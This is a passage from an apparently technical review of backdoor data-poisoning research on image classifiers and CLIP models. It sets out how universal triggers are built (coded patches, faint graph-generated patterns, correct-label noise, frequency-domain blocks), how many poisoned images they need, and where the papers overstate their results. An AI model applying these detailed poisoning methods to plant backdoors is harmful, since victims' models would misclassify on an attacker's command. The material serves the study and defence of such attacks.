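### How the attack makes its triggers

Schneider and colleagues assume an attacker who has the labelled training set and can change both the images and the labels of a small part of it, which makes this a dirty-label attack. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model but can download a surrogate. The attack has five steps.

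First, the attacker runs 25 images from each class through the surrogate and records their representations, which are long vectors. A trigger that encoded every number in a vector would be too complicated for a model to learn from a few examples.

The attacker therefore shortens the vectors with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s. It looks for directions in which the classes lie far apart compared with the spread of images inside each class. For a direction w, it maximizes

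J(w) = (wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

where S_B measures the scatter of the class means and S_W the scatter of the images around their own class mean. If all dogs have similar values along a direction and all trucks have very different ones, J is large. Schneider and colleagues keep the 30 best directions, so each image now has 30 numbers, or features.

In the third step, the attacker averages the shortened vectors within each class. This gives a mean M_c for every class c, and the average of all these means is the centroid m. The attacker then compares each class with the centroid, one feature at a time:

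bᵢ = 1 if the i-th feature of M_c is greater than that of m, and 0 otherwise

This gives each class a 30-bit code. Classes that the surrogate represents similarly have similar codes. The codes for two breeds of terrier might differ in only a few bits, while those for a terrier and a teapot might differ in half of the 30.

Next, the attacker turns the code into a picture. In the patch version, each bit becomes a black or white square of 8 by 8 pixels, and the 30 squares form a grid in the top left corner, covering 3.8 per cent of the image. In the blended version, the attacker divides the whole image into 30 rectangles, gives each one of two colours according to its bit, and blends the colours into the image with a weight of a = 0.2.

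Finally, for each class, the attacker takes a random training image, adds that class's trigger and changes the label to that class. With 2,000 poisoned images and 1,000 classes, each class gets two. Once the victim has trained the model, the attacker can add any class's trigger to any new image.

### An example with four classes

Suppose there are only four classes and three features, which measure how much the image looks like a vehicle, how much water it shows, and how large the object is. Real features from discriminant analysis are rarely this easy to interpret. The class means might be as follows.

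| | Vehicle | Water | Size | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 9 | 2 | 7 | 1 0 1 |
| Frog | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 1 0 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 0 1 |
| Ship | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 1 1 |
| Centroid | 5 | 5 | 6 | |

Each trigger is a row of three squares, white for 1 and black for 0. The attacker poisons some images with the triggers for truck, frog and horse, but none with the trigger for ship.

In the poisoned images, the first square is white when the label is "truck" and black when it is "frog" or "horse". The network can lower its loss by learning to raise the vehicle feature when this square is white and reduce it when the square is black. The second square is white for frogs and black for trucks and horses, so the network can link it to water in the same way. The third is white for trucks and horses and black for frogs, so it can be linked to size. After training on these three classes, the network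 has seen every square in both colours. The ship trigger is three white squares, which stand for vehicle, water and large size.

To see that this can be enough, write each feature of an ordinary image as +1 if it is high and −1 if it is low. Let the score of a class be the sum of the features, with a minus sign wherever the class's code has a 0. Suppose also that the network has learned to shift a feature up by 2 for a white square and down by 2 for a black one. A photograph of a frog has the features (−1, +1, −1). With the ship trigger they become (1, 3, 1), and the scores are:

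- ship: 1 + 3 + 1 = 5
- frog: −1 + 3 − 1 = 1
- truck: 1 − 3 + 1 = −1
- horse: −1 − 3 + 1 = −3

The network classifies the frog as a ship, although the attacker never labeled a poisoned image "ship". It learned from ordinary photographs of ships that they are large vehicles on water, and it learned what the squares do from the other three classes.

The transfer might fail, because no training image had the first two squares both white and the network could have learned each row as a whole, such as white-black-white for trucks. Three white squares might then have no effect. One or two poisoned ship images would supply the missing combination. If the attacker had instead given each class a row of random colours, a square's colour would be unrelated to whether the class was a vehicle, and the three poisoned classes would help little with the fourth.

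In the full attack, about half the classes should lie on each side of the centroid for a typical feature. Across 2,000 poisoned images, each square then appears about 1,000 times in each colour, but most complete grids appear only twice.

Schneider and colleagues call the effect inter-class poison transferability. They define it to mean that if the average success rate on a set of classes A goes up, so does the average success rate on a set B that has no classes in common with A.

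### Results on 1,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-18 as the victim's model. They compared it with an attack that gives each class a grid of 30 randomly coloured squares, in the same position and of the same size. Average success rates, in per cent:

| Poisoned images | Per class | Poison rate | Patch, coded | Patch, random | Blended, coded | Blended, random |
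|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.16 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.39 | 95.5 | 2.1 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.62 | 95.7 | 100 | 92.9 | 0.1 |

The backdoored models classified between 68.5 and 69.8 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 68.5 per cent for a model without a backdoor, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the attack. Data augmentation had made the small corner pattern of Turner and colleagues almost useless on CIFAR-10. The victim's training here also included augmentation, but the coded patch covers about four times as large a share of the image.

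Success rates varied widely between classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median was 98 per cent and the mean about 80. For at least one class the attack never worked, even with 5,000 poisoned images. An attacker could therefore control most classes almost completely but could not be sure in advance of controlling a particular one.

The coded triggers lose their advantage once poisoned images are plentiful. With 8,000 poisoned images, or eight per class, the random patches worked every time and the coded ones did not. The naive estimate of 120 images per class was therefore far too high for these patches. In this experiment, coded triggers only reduced the number of images needed per class from somewhere between five and eight to two to five.

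The number of poisoned images that separate triggers need evidently depends heavily on the experimental setup. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, separate patches failed on Tiny-ImageNet with about 50 poisoned images per class. The two groups used different patches, image sizes and training settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

Random triggers also depend on how long the victim trains. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learned them only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, but then learned them almost completely. If the victim stops training as soon as accuracy levels off, the network may never learn the backdoor. The network learned the coded triggers gradually from the start, along with its ordinary task, so stopping early enough to avoid them would considerably reduce clean accuracy.

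Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling of about 96 per cent to the length of the code. Two classes that lie on the same side of the centroid in all 30 features have the same code and hence the same trigger. The model gives each triggered image only one label, so the success rates of the two classes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. The average success rate therefore can't exceed the number of different codes divided by the number of classes. An average of 95.7 per cent on 1,000 classes requires at least 957 different codes, and a few dozen duplicates would account for the remaining 4.3 per cent. A longer code would separate the classes better, but Schneider and colleagues expect that the attacker would need more poisoned images to teach it.

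However, thirty bits can be enough. On a dataset with 2,000 classes, the same code length gave a success rate of 99.73 per cent, which requires at least 1,995 different codes. That experiment used a different surrogate, so the duplicate codes on ImageNet-1K may have resulted more from the surrogate's features than from the number of bits.

The comparison with random triggers doesn't isolate the effect of matching patterns to classes, because the coded patches use only black and white while the random ones use many colours. A better control would keep the same black-and-white codes but shuffle them among the classes. If the shuffled codes did much worse, the match between code and class would explain the difference.

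### Larger datasets

Schneider and colleagues then tried three larger sets, made from the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes of the full ImageNet collection. They poisoned 12,000 images each time and trained a larger network, ResNet-101. Success rates are again in per cent:

| Classes | Training images | Poisoned images per class | Poison rate | Patch, coded | Patch, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
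| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 6 | 0.40 | 99.73 | 99.98 |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 3 | 0.22 | 91.75 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 2 | 0.15 | 47.31 | 0.02 |

In the abstract of the ICLR 2024 version, Schneider and colleagues claim control of models with up to 6,000 classes from poisoning only 0.15 per cent of the training data. Those two numbers come from the last row, where the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time. That is remarkable with two altered images per class, since guessing would succeed about 0.02 per cent of the time, but "control" is a strong word for it. The largest number of classes for which the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time was 4,000, at a poison rate of 0.22 per cent.

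On 2,000 classes, the random patches worked slightly better than the coded ones, as they had on ImageNet-1K with eight images per class. On 4,000 classes, with three images per class, the random patches had no effect. Coded triggers are therefore most useful to an attacker who can alter only a few images per class.

The drop from 99.73 to 47.31 per cent has two possible causes, because the number of poisoned images stayed the same while the number of classes grew. Each class had fewer poisoned images, and the model had more classes to tell apart. A rough comparison suggests that the number of classes matters. With two poisoned images per class and almost the same poison rate, the coded patch succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time on 1,000 classes and 47.31 per cent on 6,000. The networks and surrogates differed, so this is only weak evidence, but it counts against Schneider and colleagues' expectation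 that a smaller share of poisoned images will be enough on still larger datasets, such as LAION-5B.

### Does poisoning one class help to attack another?

To measure transfer between classes, Schneider and colleagues kept exactly one poisoned image in each of 100 ImageNet-1K classes while poisoning more and more images in the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70 per cent. With random triggers, poisoning the 900 classes did not raise the success rate on the 100, which rules out the possibility that any large amount of poison makes a model easier to attack.

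The poison does not need to be spread over many classes. In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images, or about 0.36 per cent of the dataset, and reduced the number of heavily poisoned classes:

| Heavily poisoned classes | Poisoned images in each | Success on the 100 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.8% |
| 600 | 7 or 8 | 70.5% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.8% |
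| 100 | 45 | 67.7% |

This is what the four-class example would suggest. A hundred classes are enough to show the network every square in both colours many times, so it matters little which classes supply the examples.

This effect mainly helps attackers who cannot choose what their poisoned images show or which classes they fall into, such as someone who has gained control of a haphazard collection of web images. Schneider and colleagues argue that in a dataset with thousands of classes, such an attacker would rarely have enough images in any one class for a single-target attack. With coded triggers, the attacker can also use images from classes that don't matter to the attack. An attacker who could place poisoned images anywhere would gain more from five in each class of interest than from thousands elsewhere.

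Schneider and colleagues conclude that a victim who wants to protect even one class has to protect the entire dataset. Their experiment does not quite show this, because each of the 100 classes always had one poisoned image. It shows that one poisoned image in a class can be enough if the attacker has thousands of others elsewhere in the dataset. They did not report what happens when a class has none. The success rate might remain high, as in the ship example, or it might fall sharply if the network needs at least one example to connect the complete grid with the label. Repeating the experiment with 100 completely clean classes would show which of these happens.

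If a clean class were safe, a victim who cared about only a few classes could check those by hand and ignore more than a million other images. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 images per class, so one person could look through a class in an afternoon, and a picture of a teapot labelled "ambulance", with a black-and-white grid in the corner, would be hard to miss. But if people cannot see the trigger, or if the poisoned images have correct labels, the check might miss the one image that matters, and the advice to protect everything would be sound in practice.

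A victim cannot protect a class merely by making sure it contains very few poisoned images. In the experiment, a single poisoned image among about 1,300 was enough to make most attacks on the class succeed.

### Limits of the attack

Both the patch and the blended grid are visible, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who screens the data could find them. They point out that any trigger able to carry the code would work, so filtering out black-and-white grids would not stop the attack. But they expect less noticeable triggers to need more poisoned images, and they did not study how many more. Their results give some indication. With 2,000 poisoned images, switching from the patch to the blended grid reduced the success rate from 80.1 to 0.4 per cent. Lin and colleagues have since developed a version of the attack with much fainter triggers.

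All the victims in these experiments trained their models from scratch. Many users instead adapt a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, using a smaller dataset. Schneider and colleagues did not test whether poisoning that smaller dataset would plant a universal backdoor. Several standard methods they tried for repairing a trained model left most of the backdoor intact.

The attack also requires a surrogate about as accurate as the victim's model, but the two do not need to match closely in architecture or training data. On ImageNet-1K, conditions were nearly ideal for the attacker because the surrogate was a ResNet-18 with the same architecture and training dataset as the victim's model. On the larger datasets, the surrogate was CLIP, which differs from a ResNet-101 in both respects, and the attack still worked almost perfectly on 2,000 classes. It is unknown how much a poor surrogate would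 weaken the attack, and an attacker may not find a good one for specialised images, such as scans from an unusual medical device.

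## Universal triggers that are invisible or correctly labelled

The black-and-white grid used by Schneider and colleagues is easy to see, and the images that carry it are mislabelled. Later papers describe less obvious attacks on many classes and usually call them "stealthy", which can mean three different things. The trigger may be invisible to a person looking at the image. The label may match what the image shows. Or the poisoned images may be statistically inconspicuous, meaning that a particular test, such as ranking the training images by their loss, does not separate them from clean ones, although another test might.

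### One property without the others

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides a faint trigger in a small block of the image and changes the label. Someone who inspects the training set sees an ordinary truck labelled "bird". On CIFAR-10 the attack poisons 3 per cent of the data, or 1,500 images. Ranking the training images by loss, as Turner and colleagues did, would probably bring some of these to the top.

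A correct label doesn't make the trigger invisible either. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adds noise to images that keep their correct labels. Without the part of the method that limits visibility, the noise typically changed each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Correctly labelled poison can also show up in statistics. When Zeng and colleagues marked 70 per cent of one class, accuracy on that class fell.

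Wang and colleagues use a small white square as the trigger, which is visible, and their poisoned images have wrong labels. With one target class, the loss on these images falls much faster than on clean ones early in training, and some defences look for this difference. The gap shrinks as the number of target classes grows. With ten targets on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images have a higher loss than the clean ones, so a defender looking for images that the model learns unusually fast would miss them, though one looking for unusually high losses might find them.

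### Measuring visibility

Papers on faint triggers usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared difference between the n pixel values of the original image x and those of the altered image x′:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The number 255 is the largest possible pixel value. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a fainter change. At 20 dB the typical change (the square root of the MSE) is 25.5 pixel levels, at 30 dB about 8, and at 40 dB about 2.5.

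PSNR does not depend on where the changes are, so a bright mark in one corner can have the same PSNR as weak noise spread over the whole picture. Two other measures, SSIM and LPIPS, are designed to be closer to human perception. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes for the two images, and lower values mean greater similarity.

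### How IU makes its triggers

In March 2026, Lin and colleagues published IU, a universal backdoor with faint triggers for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. As in Schneider and colleagues' attack, the attacker can change both images and labels and starts from a binary code for each class. IU's codes have 50 bits.

The attacker first builds a graph with one node per class. Two classes get a link if their codes differ in fewer than t = 5 bits. If they differ in d bits, the link has the weight

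w = 0.1^(d/5)

so a pair that differs in one bit has a weight of 0.63, and a pair that differs in four has 0.16. A graph convolutional network then turns the codes into triggers. Each of its layers mixes a class's vector with those of the linked classes, in proportion to the weights, and transforms the result. The final output is one pattern per class, as large as the image and in full colour. Linked classes, such as two similar breeds of terrier, influence each other's patterns.

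To train this network, the attacker adds the pattern T_c for each class c to ordinary images x and computes two losses:

L_stealth = max(0, p − PSNR(x + T_c, x))

L_attack = −log P_s(c | x + T_c)

Here P_s is the probability that a surrogate model gives to class c. The first loss is zero once the PSNR reaches the threshold p, usually 30 dB, so the network gains nothing by making a pattern fainter than that. The second is small when the pattern makes the surrogate choose class c. The network minimizes

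L = (1 − β) L_stealth + β L_attack

with β = 0.01. Training took an hour and 44 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor. The attacker then adds the patterns to a few training images per class and changes their labels. Because a pattern doesn't depend on the image, the attacker can store all 1,000 and later add any of them to any picture.

### Results

Lin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate and trained several victims on the poisoned data. For comparison, they give the success rates of Schneider and colleagues' blended trigger. All figures are in per cent:

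| Poison rate | Images per class | Earlier blend, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-50 | IU, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2 | 0.4 | 72.0 | 79.35 | 5.10 |
| 0.39 | 5 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 90.66 | 57.72 |
| 0.62 | 8 | 92.9 | 93.8 | 93.75 | 75.37 |

Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 stayed at about 69.7 per cent. The attack worked slightly better on the larger ResNet-50 than on the surrogate's architecture, but it nearly failed on a vision transformer when only two images per class were poisoned. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of small squares and represent it differently from convolutional networks such as ResNets. Poisoning more images made up much of the difference. An attacker who can alter only two images per class and doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore runs a considerable risk of failure.

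In the abstract, Lin and colleagues claim success of up to 91.3 per cent "under poisoning rates as low as 0.16%", but the 91.3 per cent comes from ResNet-18 at a poison rate of 0.62 per cent, with p = 30 and t = 5. (One table gives this rate as 0.062 per cent, but others with the same results or settings show that this is a misprint.) The main results table gives 93.8 per cent for the same poison rate, and a test of code length gives 92.7. Lin and colleagues don't explain the differences, which may come from different visibility thresholds or chance variation between training runs.

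The links in the graph matter most when the triggers are faint. At a poison rate of 0.62 per cent, the success rates were:

| PSNR threshold | No links | Links below 5 bits | Links below 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 83.9 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| 30 dB | 15.1 | 91.3 | 77.6 |
| 34 dB | 1.1 | 82.0 | 72.0 |

With too many links, the triggers seem to interfere with one another. The type of network matters too. A graph attention network, which learns the link strengths itself, reached only 27 per cent, and a graph transformer 0.08 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights, taken directly from the class codes, make the triggers reinforce each other.

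They also offer a mathematical explanation. Let Δₖ be the average amount by which the trigger raises the target's score relative to that of another class k. They divide the mean of the Δₖ by their standard deviation to get an index S, and derive the bound

success rate ≥ 1 − (K − 1) e^(−S²/2)

for K classes. In the setting with 91.3 per cent success, they measured S = 6.19. With K = 1,000, the bound then promises a success rate above 99.999 per cent, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. One likely culprit is that Δₖ describes how far the trigger moves the scores and ignores where they started. If a clear photograph of a frog begins with a large lead for "frog", a positive push toward "ship" may still be too small.

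### What IU improves on

The jump from 0.4 to 72 per cent looks large because Lin and colleagues compare IU only with the blended version of the earlier attack. Schneider and colleagues' patch version reached 80.1 per cent at the same poison rate and also beat IU at the other two rates in the table. IU therefore makes universal backdoors work with fainter triggers, for which the earlier method needed more poisoned images, rather than making them more effective in general.

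The comparison isn't quite like for like even among blended triggers, because the earlier attack used 30-bit codes. At a poison rate of 0.62 per cent, IU's success rose from 83.8 per cent with 40 bits to 92.7 per cent with 50 and 95.3 per cent with 60. With 40 bits, it did worse than the earlier blend did with 30. Schneider and colleagues had expected longer codes to need more poisoned images, but at this poison rate the benefit of telling the classes apart evidently outweighed that disadvantage.

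How faint the triggers are depends on the measure. The earlier blend has a PSNR of 19.3 dB, a typical change of about 28 levels, compared with 8 levels for IU at 30 dB. By SSIM and LPIPS, however, IU's triggers at the 26 and 28 dB thresholds damage the image more than the old blend does:

| | PSNR | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier blend | 19.3 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
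| IU, threshold 26 | 26.4 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, threshold 28 | 28.7 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, threshold 30 | 30.0 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, threshold 34 | 34.1 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

This is plausibly because the blend shifts large rectangles evenly, which leaves edges and textures mostly intact, while IU adds fine noise. At 30 dB and above, IU is better on all three measures, though only slightly on LPIPS at first. Lin and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible based on these measures and some enlarged pictures. They didn't ask people to pick out the altered images, as Nguyen and Tran did for WaNet.

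Lin and colleagues also don't report a control experiment measuring how often IU's patterns fool a clean victim model. Some might, because IU trains them to fool a clean surrogate, which makes them adversarial perturbations even without poisoning. Poisoning clearly matters a lot, since success rises steeply with the poison rate on the vision transformer. But without the control, nobody can tell how much of the 72 per cent success rate on ResNet-18 depends on the poison.

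### Correct labels on up to 100 classes

FFCBA, the attack with correct labels, does include a control that applies its triggers to unpoisoned networks. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the triggers alone sent 27 to 30 per cent of images to the chosen class in two such networks, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Poisoning raised the rate above 99 per cent.

When the poisoned images are correctly labelled and the attack targets many classes, the attacker must make the model rely on a trigger for every class at once and keep those triggers distinct. Yin and colleagues ran Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack separately for each class, and the average success rate was only 11 per cent.

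FFCBA's solution is a generator that takes an image and a class and produces noise for that image. Its two versions train the generator differently. In the first, the attacker adds strong edges and textures from another image to a bird picture, so that a surrogate model often no longer recognises the bird. The generator then learns to add noise that makes the surrogate classify the picture as a bird again and moves the picture's representation close to the average for birds. The noise must therefore carry bird features strong enough to override the disturbance. When this noise is added to an undisturbed bird picture, it is a stronger sign of the label than the bird itself, so the victim model learns to rely on it.

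The second version trains the generator to alter pictures of other classes so that the surrogate classifies them as birds, and then adjusts it on real birds. Most of the dataset isn't birds, so the generator has far more pictures to learn from. This helps when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. In the worst of the cross-architecture tests on ImageNet100, the first version fell to 62 per cent, while the second stayed at 99 per cent or above.

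Yin and colleagues poisoned 0.4 per cent each of CIFAR-10, a 90-class set of animal pictures and ImageNet100. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a ResNet-18 or VGG19 victim, both versions of the attack succeeded between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the time. Making the noise fainter barely lowered the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the second version succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time at both 21 dB and 33.5 dB.

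These victims were easier to attack than IU's in one respect, because they started from pretrained weights, whereas Lin and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. A pretrained network already has features for many common objects, and these may resemble the surrogate's. If they do, the network needs few examples to connect the noise with a class.

### Faint triggers in separate places

In SFIBA, the attacker keeps the triggers apart by dividing the image into small blocks with gaps between them and assigning each class one block and one colour channel (red, green or blue). Salem and colleagues had also given each class its own area, but their patterns were visible.

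The attacker uses a Fourier transform to split the part of the picture inside the block into waves of different frequencies. The strengths of the waves can change somewhat without altering the recognisable shapes, which depend more on how the waves line up. The attacker mixes a little of a trigger image into the strengths, converts the result back into pixels and keeps only its horizontal or vertical details. Neighbouring blocks use different directions so that the model can still tell the blocks apart if data augmentation shifts the image.

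Yin and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 and of a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, and 2.5 per cent of ImageNet100. The attack's average success rate was between 99.2 and 99.9 per cent, with or without augmentation. They support using separate positions with a proof that a faint trigger stops working when it is moved, but the proof treats the network as a much simpler kind of model and assumes that half of the training data is poison.

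The PSNR of about 40 dB is weaker evidence of invisibility than it sounds. The method strengthens the trigger until the PSNR drops to between 40 and 42 dB, apparently measured over the whole image. On ImageNet100, a block covers only 0.22 per cent of the image, and only one of its three colour channels changes. A PSNR of 40 dB would therefore require a typical change of around 90 levels in that channel within the block. Someone who looked closely might well see this as a tiny coloured speck, though few people would notice it in passing.

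### One trigger with many targets

The all-to-X attacks of Wang and colleagues show how the number of targets affects an attack. They are not universal backdoors, because the image's true class determines the target.

Wang and colleagues sort the classes into X groups by how similar their representations are in a surrogate model, so cats and dogs may share a group. They then choose targets to maximize the total distance between the groups and their targets. The model has to make fewer fine distinctions, and the features of the original object interfere less with the new label. On CIFAR-10, with five targets and a poison rate of 0.2 per cent, this method raised the success rate from about 51 to 73 per cent. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the success rate reached 87.7 per cent.

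On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the optimised mappings beat random or cyclic ones by an average of 25.8 percentage points with ten targets, but only 5.7 with 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average gain was 22 points with 20 targets and 6.4 with 200. The gain is smaller when every class has its own target because there are no groups left to optimise. At a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, none of the mappings worked on Tiny-ImageNet.

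Wang and colleagues also tried six defences on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, all six cut the success rate of a single-target attack from 97.4 per cent to about 12 per cent or less. With several targets, the attack's success rate stayed above 70 per cent in half of the tests. But at a poison rate of 0.2 per cent, the defence that looks for fast-learned images cut the optimised attack's success rate to below 4 per cent for every number of targets they tested.

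Having many targets is not enough for a backdoor to resist these defences. Wang and colleagues tested One-to-N, an older attack with a different trigger for each target, against one of the six. Its success rate fell below 40 per cent, whereas all-to-X attacks with five or more targets kept rates between 43 and 73 per cent. In One-to-N the trigger alone determines the model's output, so the model can rely on it completely, as it can with a single target. A universal backdoor has the same weakness in principle, since its output doesn't depend on the true class either.

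### From 200 classes to 1,000

The table gives results on the largest datasets for which the papers state exact success rates.

| Attack | Trigger and label | Classes | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU | Faint pattern for each class, wrong label | 1,000 | 0.16–0.62% | 72–94% on ResNet-18 |
| FFCBA | Noise for each image and class, correct label | 100 | 0.4% | Over 99% |
| SFIBA | Faint trigger in a separate block, wrong label | 100 | 2.5% | Over 99% |
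| All-to-X | One white square, wrong label | 10, with 5 targets | 0.2–1% | 73–88% |

An attack's success on a few classes is a poor guide to its success on 1,000. In the FFCBA experiments, One-to-N succeeded 42 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 but 12 per cent on ImageNet100 with the same architecture. IU, by contrast, did worse with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded only 23.3 per cent of the time at a poison rate of 0.16 per cent and 72 per cent at 0.62 per cent, although the higher rate gives about 31 poisoned images per class, compared with eight on ImageNet-1K. Lin and colleagues think ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another.

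SFIBA would probably require the attacker to alter many more images to target all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The layout for ImageNet100 has room for 300 targets. Blocks of 6 by 6 pixels would make room for more than 1,000, and in single-target tests on CIFAR-10 even 4-by-4 blocks were large enough. But SFIBA is designed to keep its triggers from affecting each other, so poisoning one class should do little to help the attack on another. At a poisoning rate of 2.5 per cent, the attacker would have to alter about 32,000 images of ImageNet-1K, compared with 2,000 for IU at its lowest rate.

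FFCBA has a better chance, because its noise resembles the natural features of each class and similar classes might share some of it. Keeping the poison rate at 0.4 per cent would mean about five images per class. But the generator would have to produce 1,000 distinguishable kinds of noise, including different kinds for dog breeds that the victim model confuses. Nobody has yet tested it on that many classes or on a large model trained from scratch.

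An all-to-X attack with 1,000 separate targets has a lower maximum success rate, because it depends on the true class and a ResNet-18 identifies only about 70 per cent of ImageNet-1K images correctly. Grouping similar classes would raise the maximum, since mistaking one terrier breed for another would no longer matter, but the attacker would have fewer targets.

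## How few poisoned images are enough

Most of the attacks described so far used datasets of between 50,000 and a few million images, but some image models train on hundreds of millions. Whether the attacks would work at that scale depends on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of images. If it is a share, the attacker's work grows with the dataset:

0.01% of 3 million = 300 images

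0.01% of 400 million = 40,000 images

If 300 poisoned images are enough for a dataset of any size, they would make up only 0.000075 per cent of a dataset of 400 million images. Larger datasets would then be harder to clean and easier to attack, because they offer more places to insert an image.

The number of poisoned images an attack needs may stay fixed as the dataset grows, or it may grow too. If the trigger appears only in the poisoned images, adding clean images should barely weaken the attack as long as training still passes over each poisoned image as often. If the victim instead trains for a fixed number of steps, a larger dataset means fewer passes over each poisoned image and a weaker backdoor. An attacker who wants to change the meaning of something common, such as the word "dog", has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, so the number of poisoned images should grow with the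 number of clean ones.

Results on ordinary classifiers suggest that the number of poisoned images needed stays roughly fixed as the training set grows. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisoned images among 50,000, and Chen and colleagues used 115 among 600,000. But the two studies also used different triggers, models and tasks.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pretraining, learns from images with captions instead of class labels. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In each training step, the model takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity s_jk between every image j and every caption k. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the loss as

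L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ log [exp(s_jj/τ) / Σₖ exp(s_jk/τ)] − (1/2N) Σₖ log [exp(s_kk/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_jk/τ)]

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The first sum is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the others.

To use the model as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

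The captions usually come straight from web pages, and nobody reads them before training. The main weakness of dirty-label attacks on ordinary classifiers is that they have to get past a human reviewer, and an attacker who pairs a picture with the wrong caption doesn't have this problem. Automatic filters remove some mismatched pairs, but they are designed to reduce noise rather than catch attacks.

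### A backdoor from 300 images

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to test such attacks on image-text models. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and used them to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The first experiments tested targeted poisoning. The attacker picks one image and a wrong class, such as "basketball", and adds copies of the image to the training set with captions that mention basketball. Three copies, or 0.0001 per cent of the data, were enough to make the model misclassify the image as intended 40 per cent of the time.

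To plant a backdoor, researchers put a small checkerboard patch, covering about half a per cent of the picture, on many different images and paired these with captions that mention the target class. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01 per cent of the training set, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, which took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

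A model trained on image-caption pairs can lower its loss on a poisoned pair by moving the image's vector toward the caption's or the caption's vector toward the image's. Only the first plants a backdoor in the image network, so the attacker faces a problem that doesn't arise with class labels. Carlini and Terzis addressed this by using many different captions, since it is easier for the model to change how it responds to one patch than to move the vectors of hundreds of captions.

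Huang and colleagues compare the 0.01 per cent with poison rates of 1 to 10 per cent for supervised learning, and call CLIP extremely vulnerable. This overstates the contrast, since Zeng and colleagues' patch attack with mislabelled images succeeded 88 per cent of the time after poisoning only 0.05 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 25 images. The CLIP models needed more poisoned images than that small classifier did. CLIP-style models are more exposed mainly because their data is easier to tamper with, and it is much less clear that they learn a trigger from fewer examples.

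### Testing number against share

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset. Training 32 models for every setting would have cost too much, so they replaced the success rate with a steadier measure, based on how similar the model finds two images when both carry the trigger:

z = (mean similarity of triggered pairs − mean similarity of ordinary pairs) / standard deviation for ordinary pairs

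In a model trained with 0.01 per cent poisoned data, pairs of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs, a difference of about five standard deviations. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation.)

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned images fixed and trained on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million samples. With 300 poisoned images, z stayed almost the same throughout, although the poison rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 per cent. With 75, z was just as high with up to a million samples but fell at two and three million. They suggest that once the number of poisoned images passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

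However, the results fit a threshold in the share of poisoned images equally well. Seventy-five images are 0.0075 per cent of one million and 0.00375 per cent of two million. If the attack works fully whenever the share is above 0.005 per cent, 300 images should succeed at every size in the experiment, because their share never fell below 0.01 per cent. Separating the two explanations would require putting 300 poisoned images into at least 8 million samples, where their share would be as low as it was when 75 images began to fail.

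The results for targeted poisoning don't settle the question either. On a second dataset, with 15 million images, 15 poisoned copies succeeded 20 per cent of the time. That is half the success rate of three copies in 3 million, although the poisoned share is the same. Each rate is based on 32 models, so the difference could be due to chance. But if only the number of copies mattered, 15 should have done better than three.

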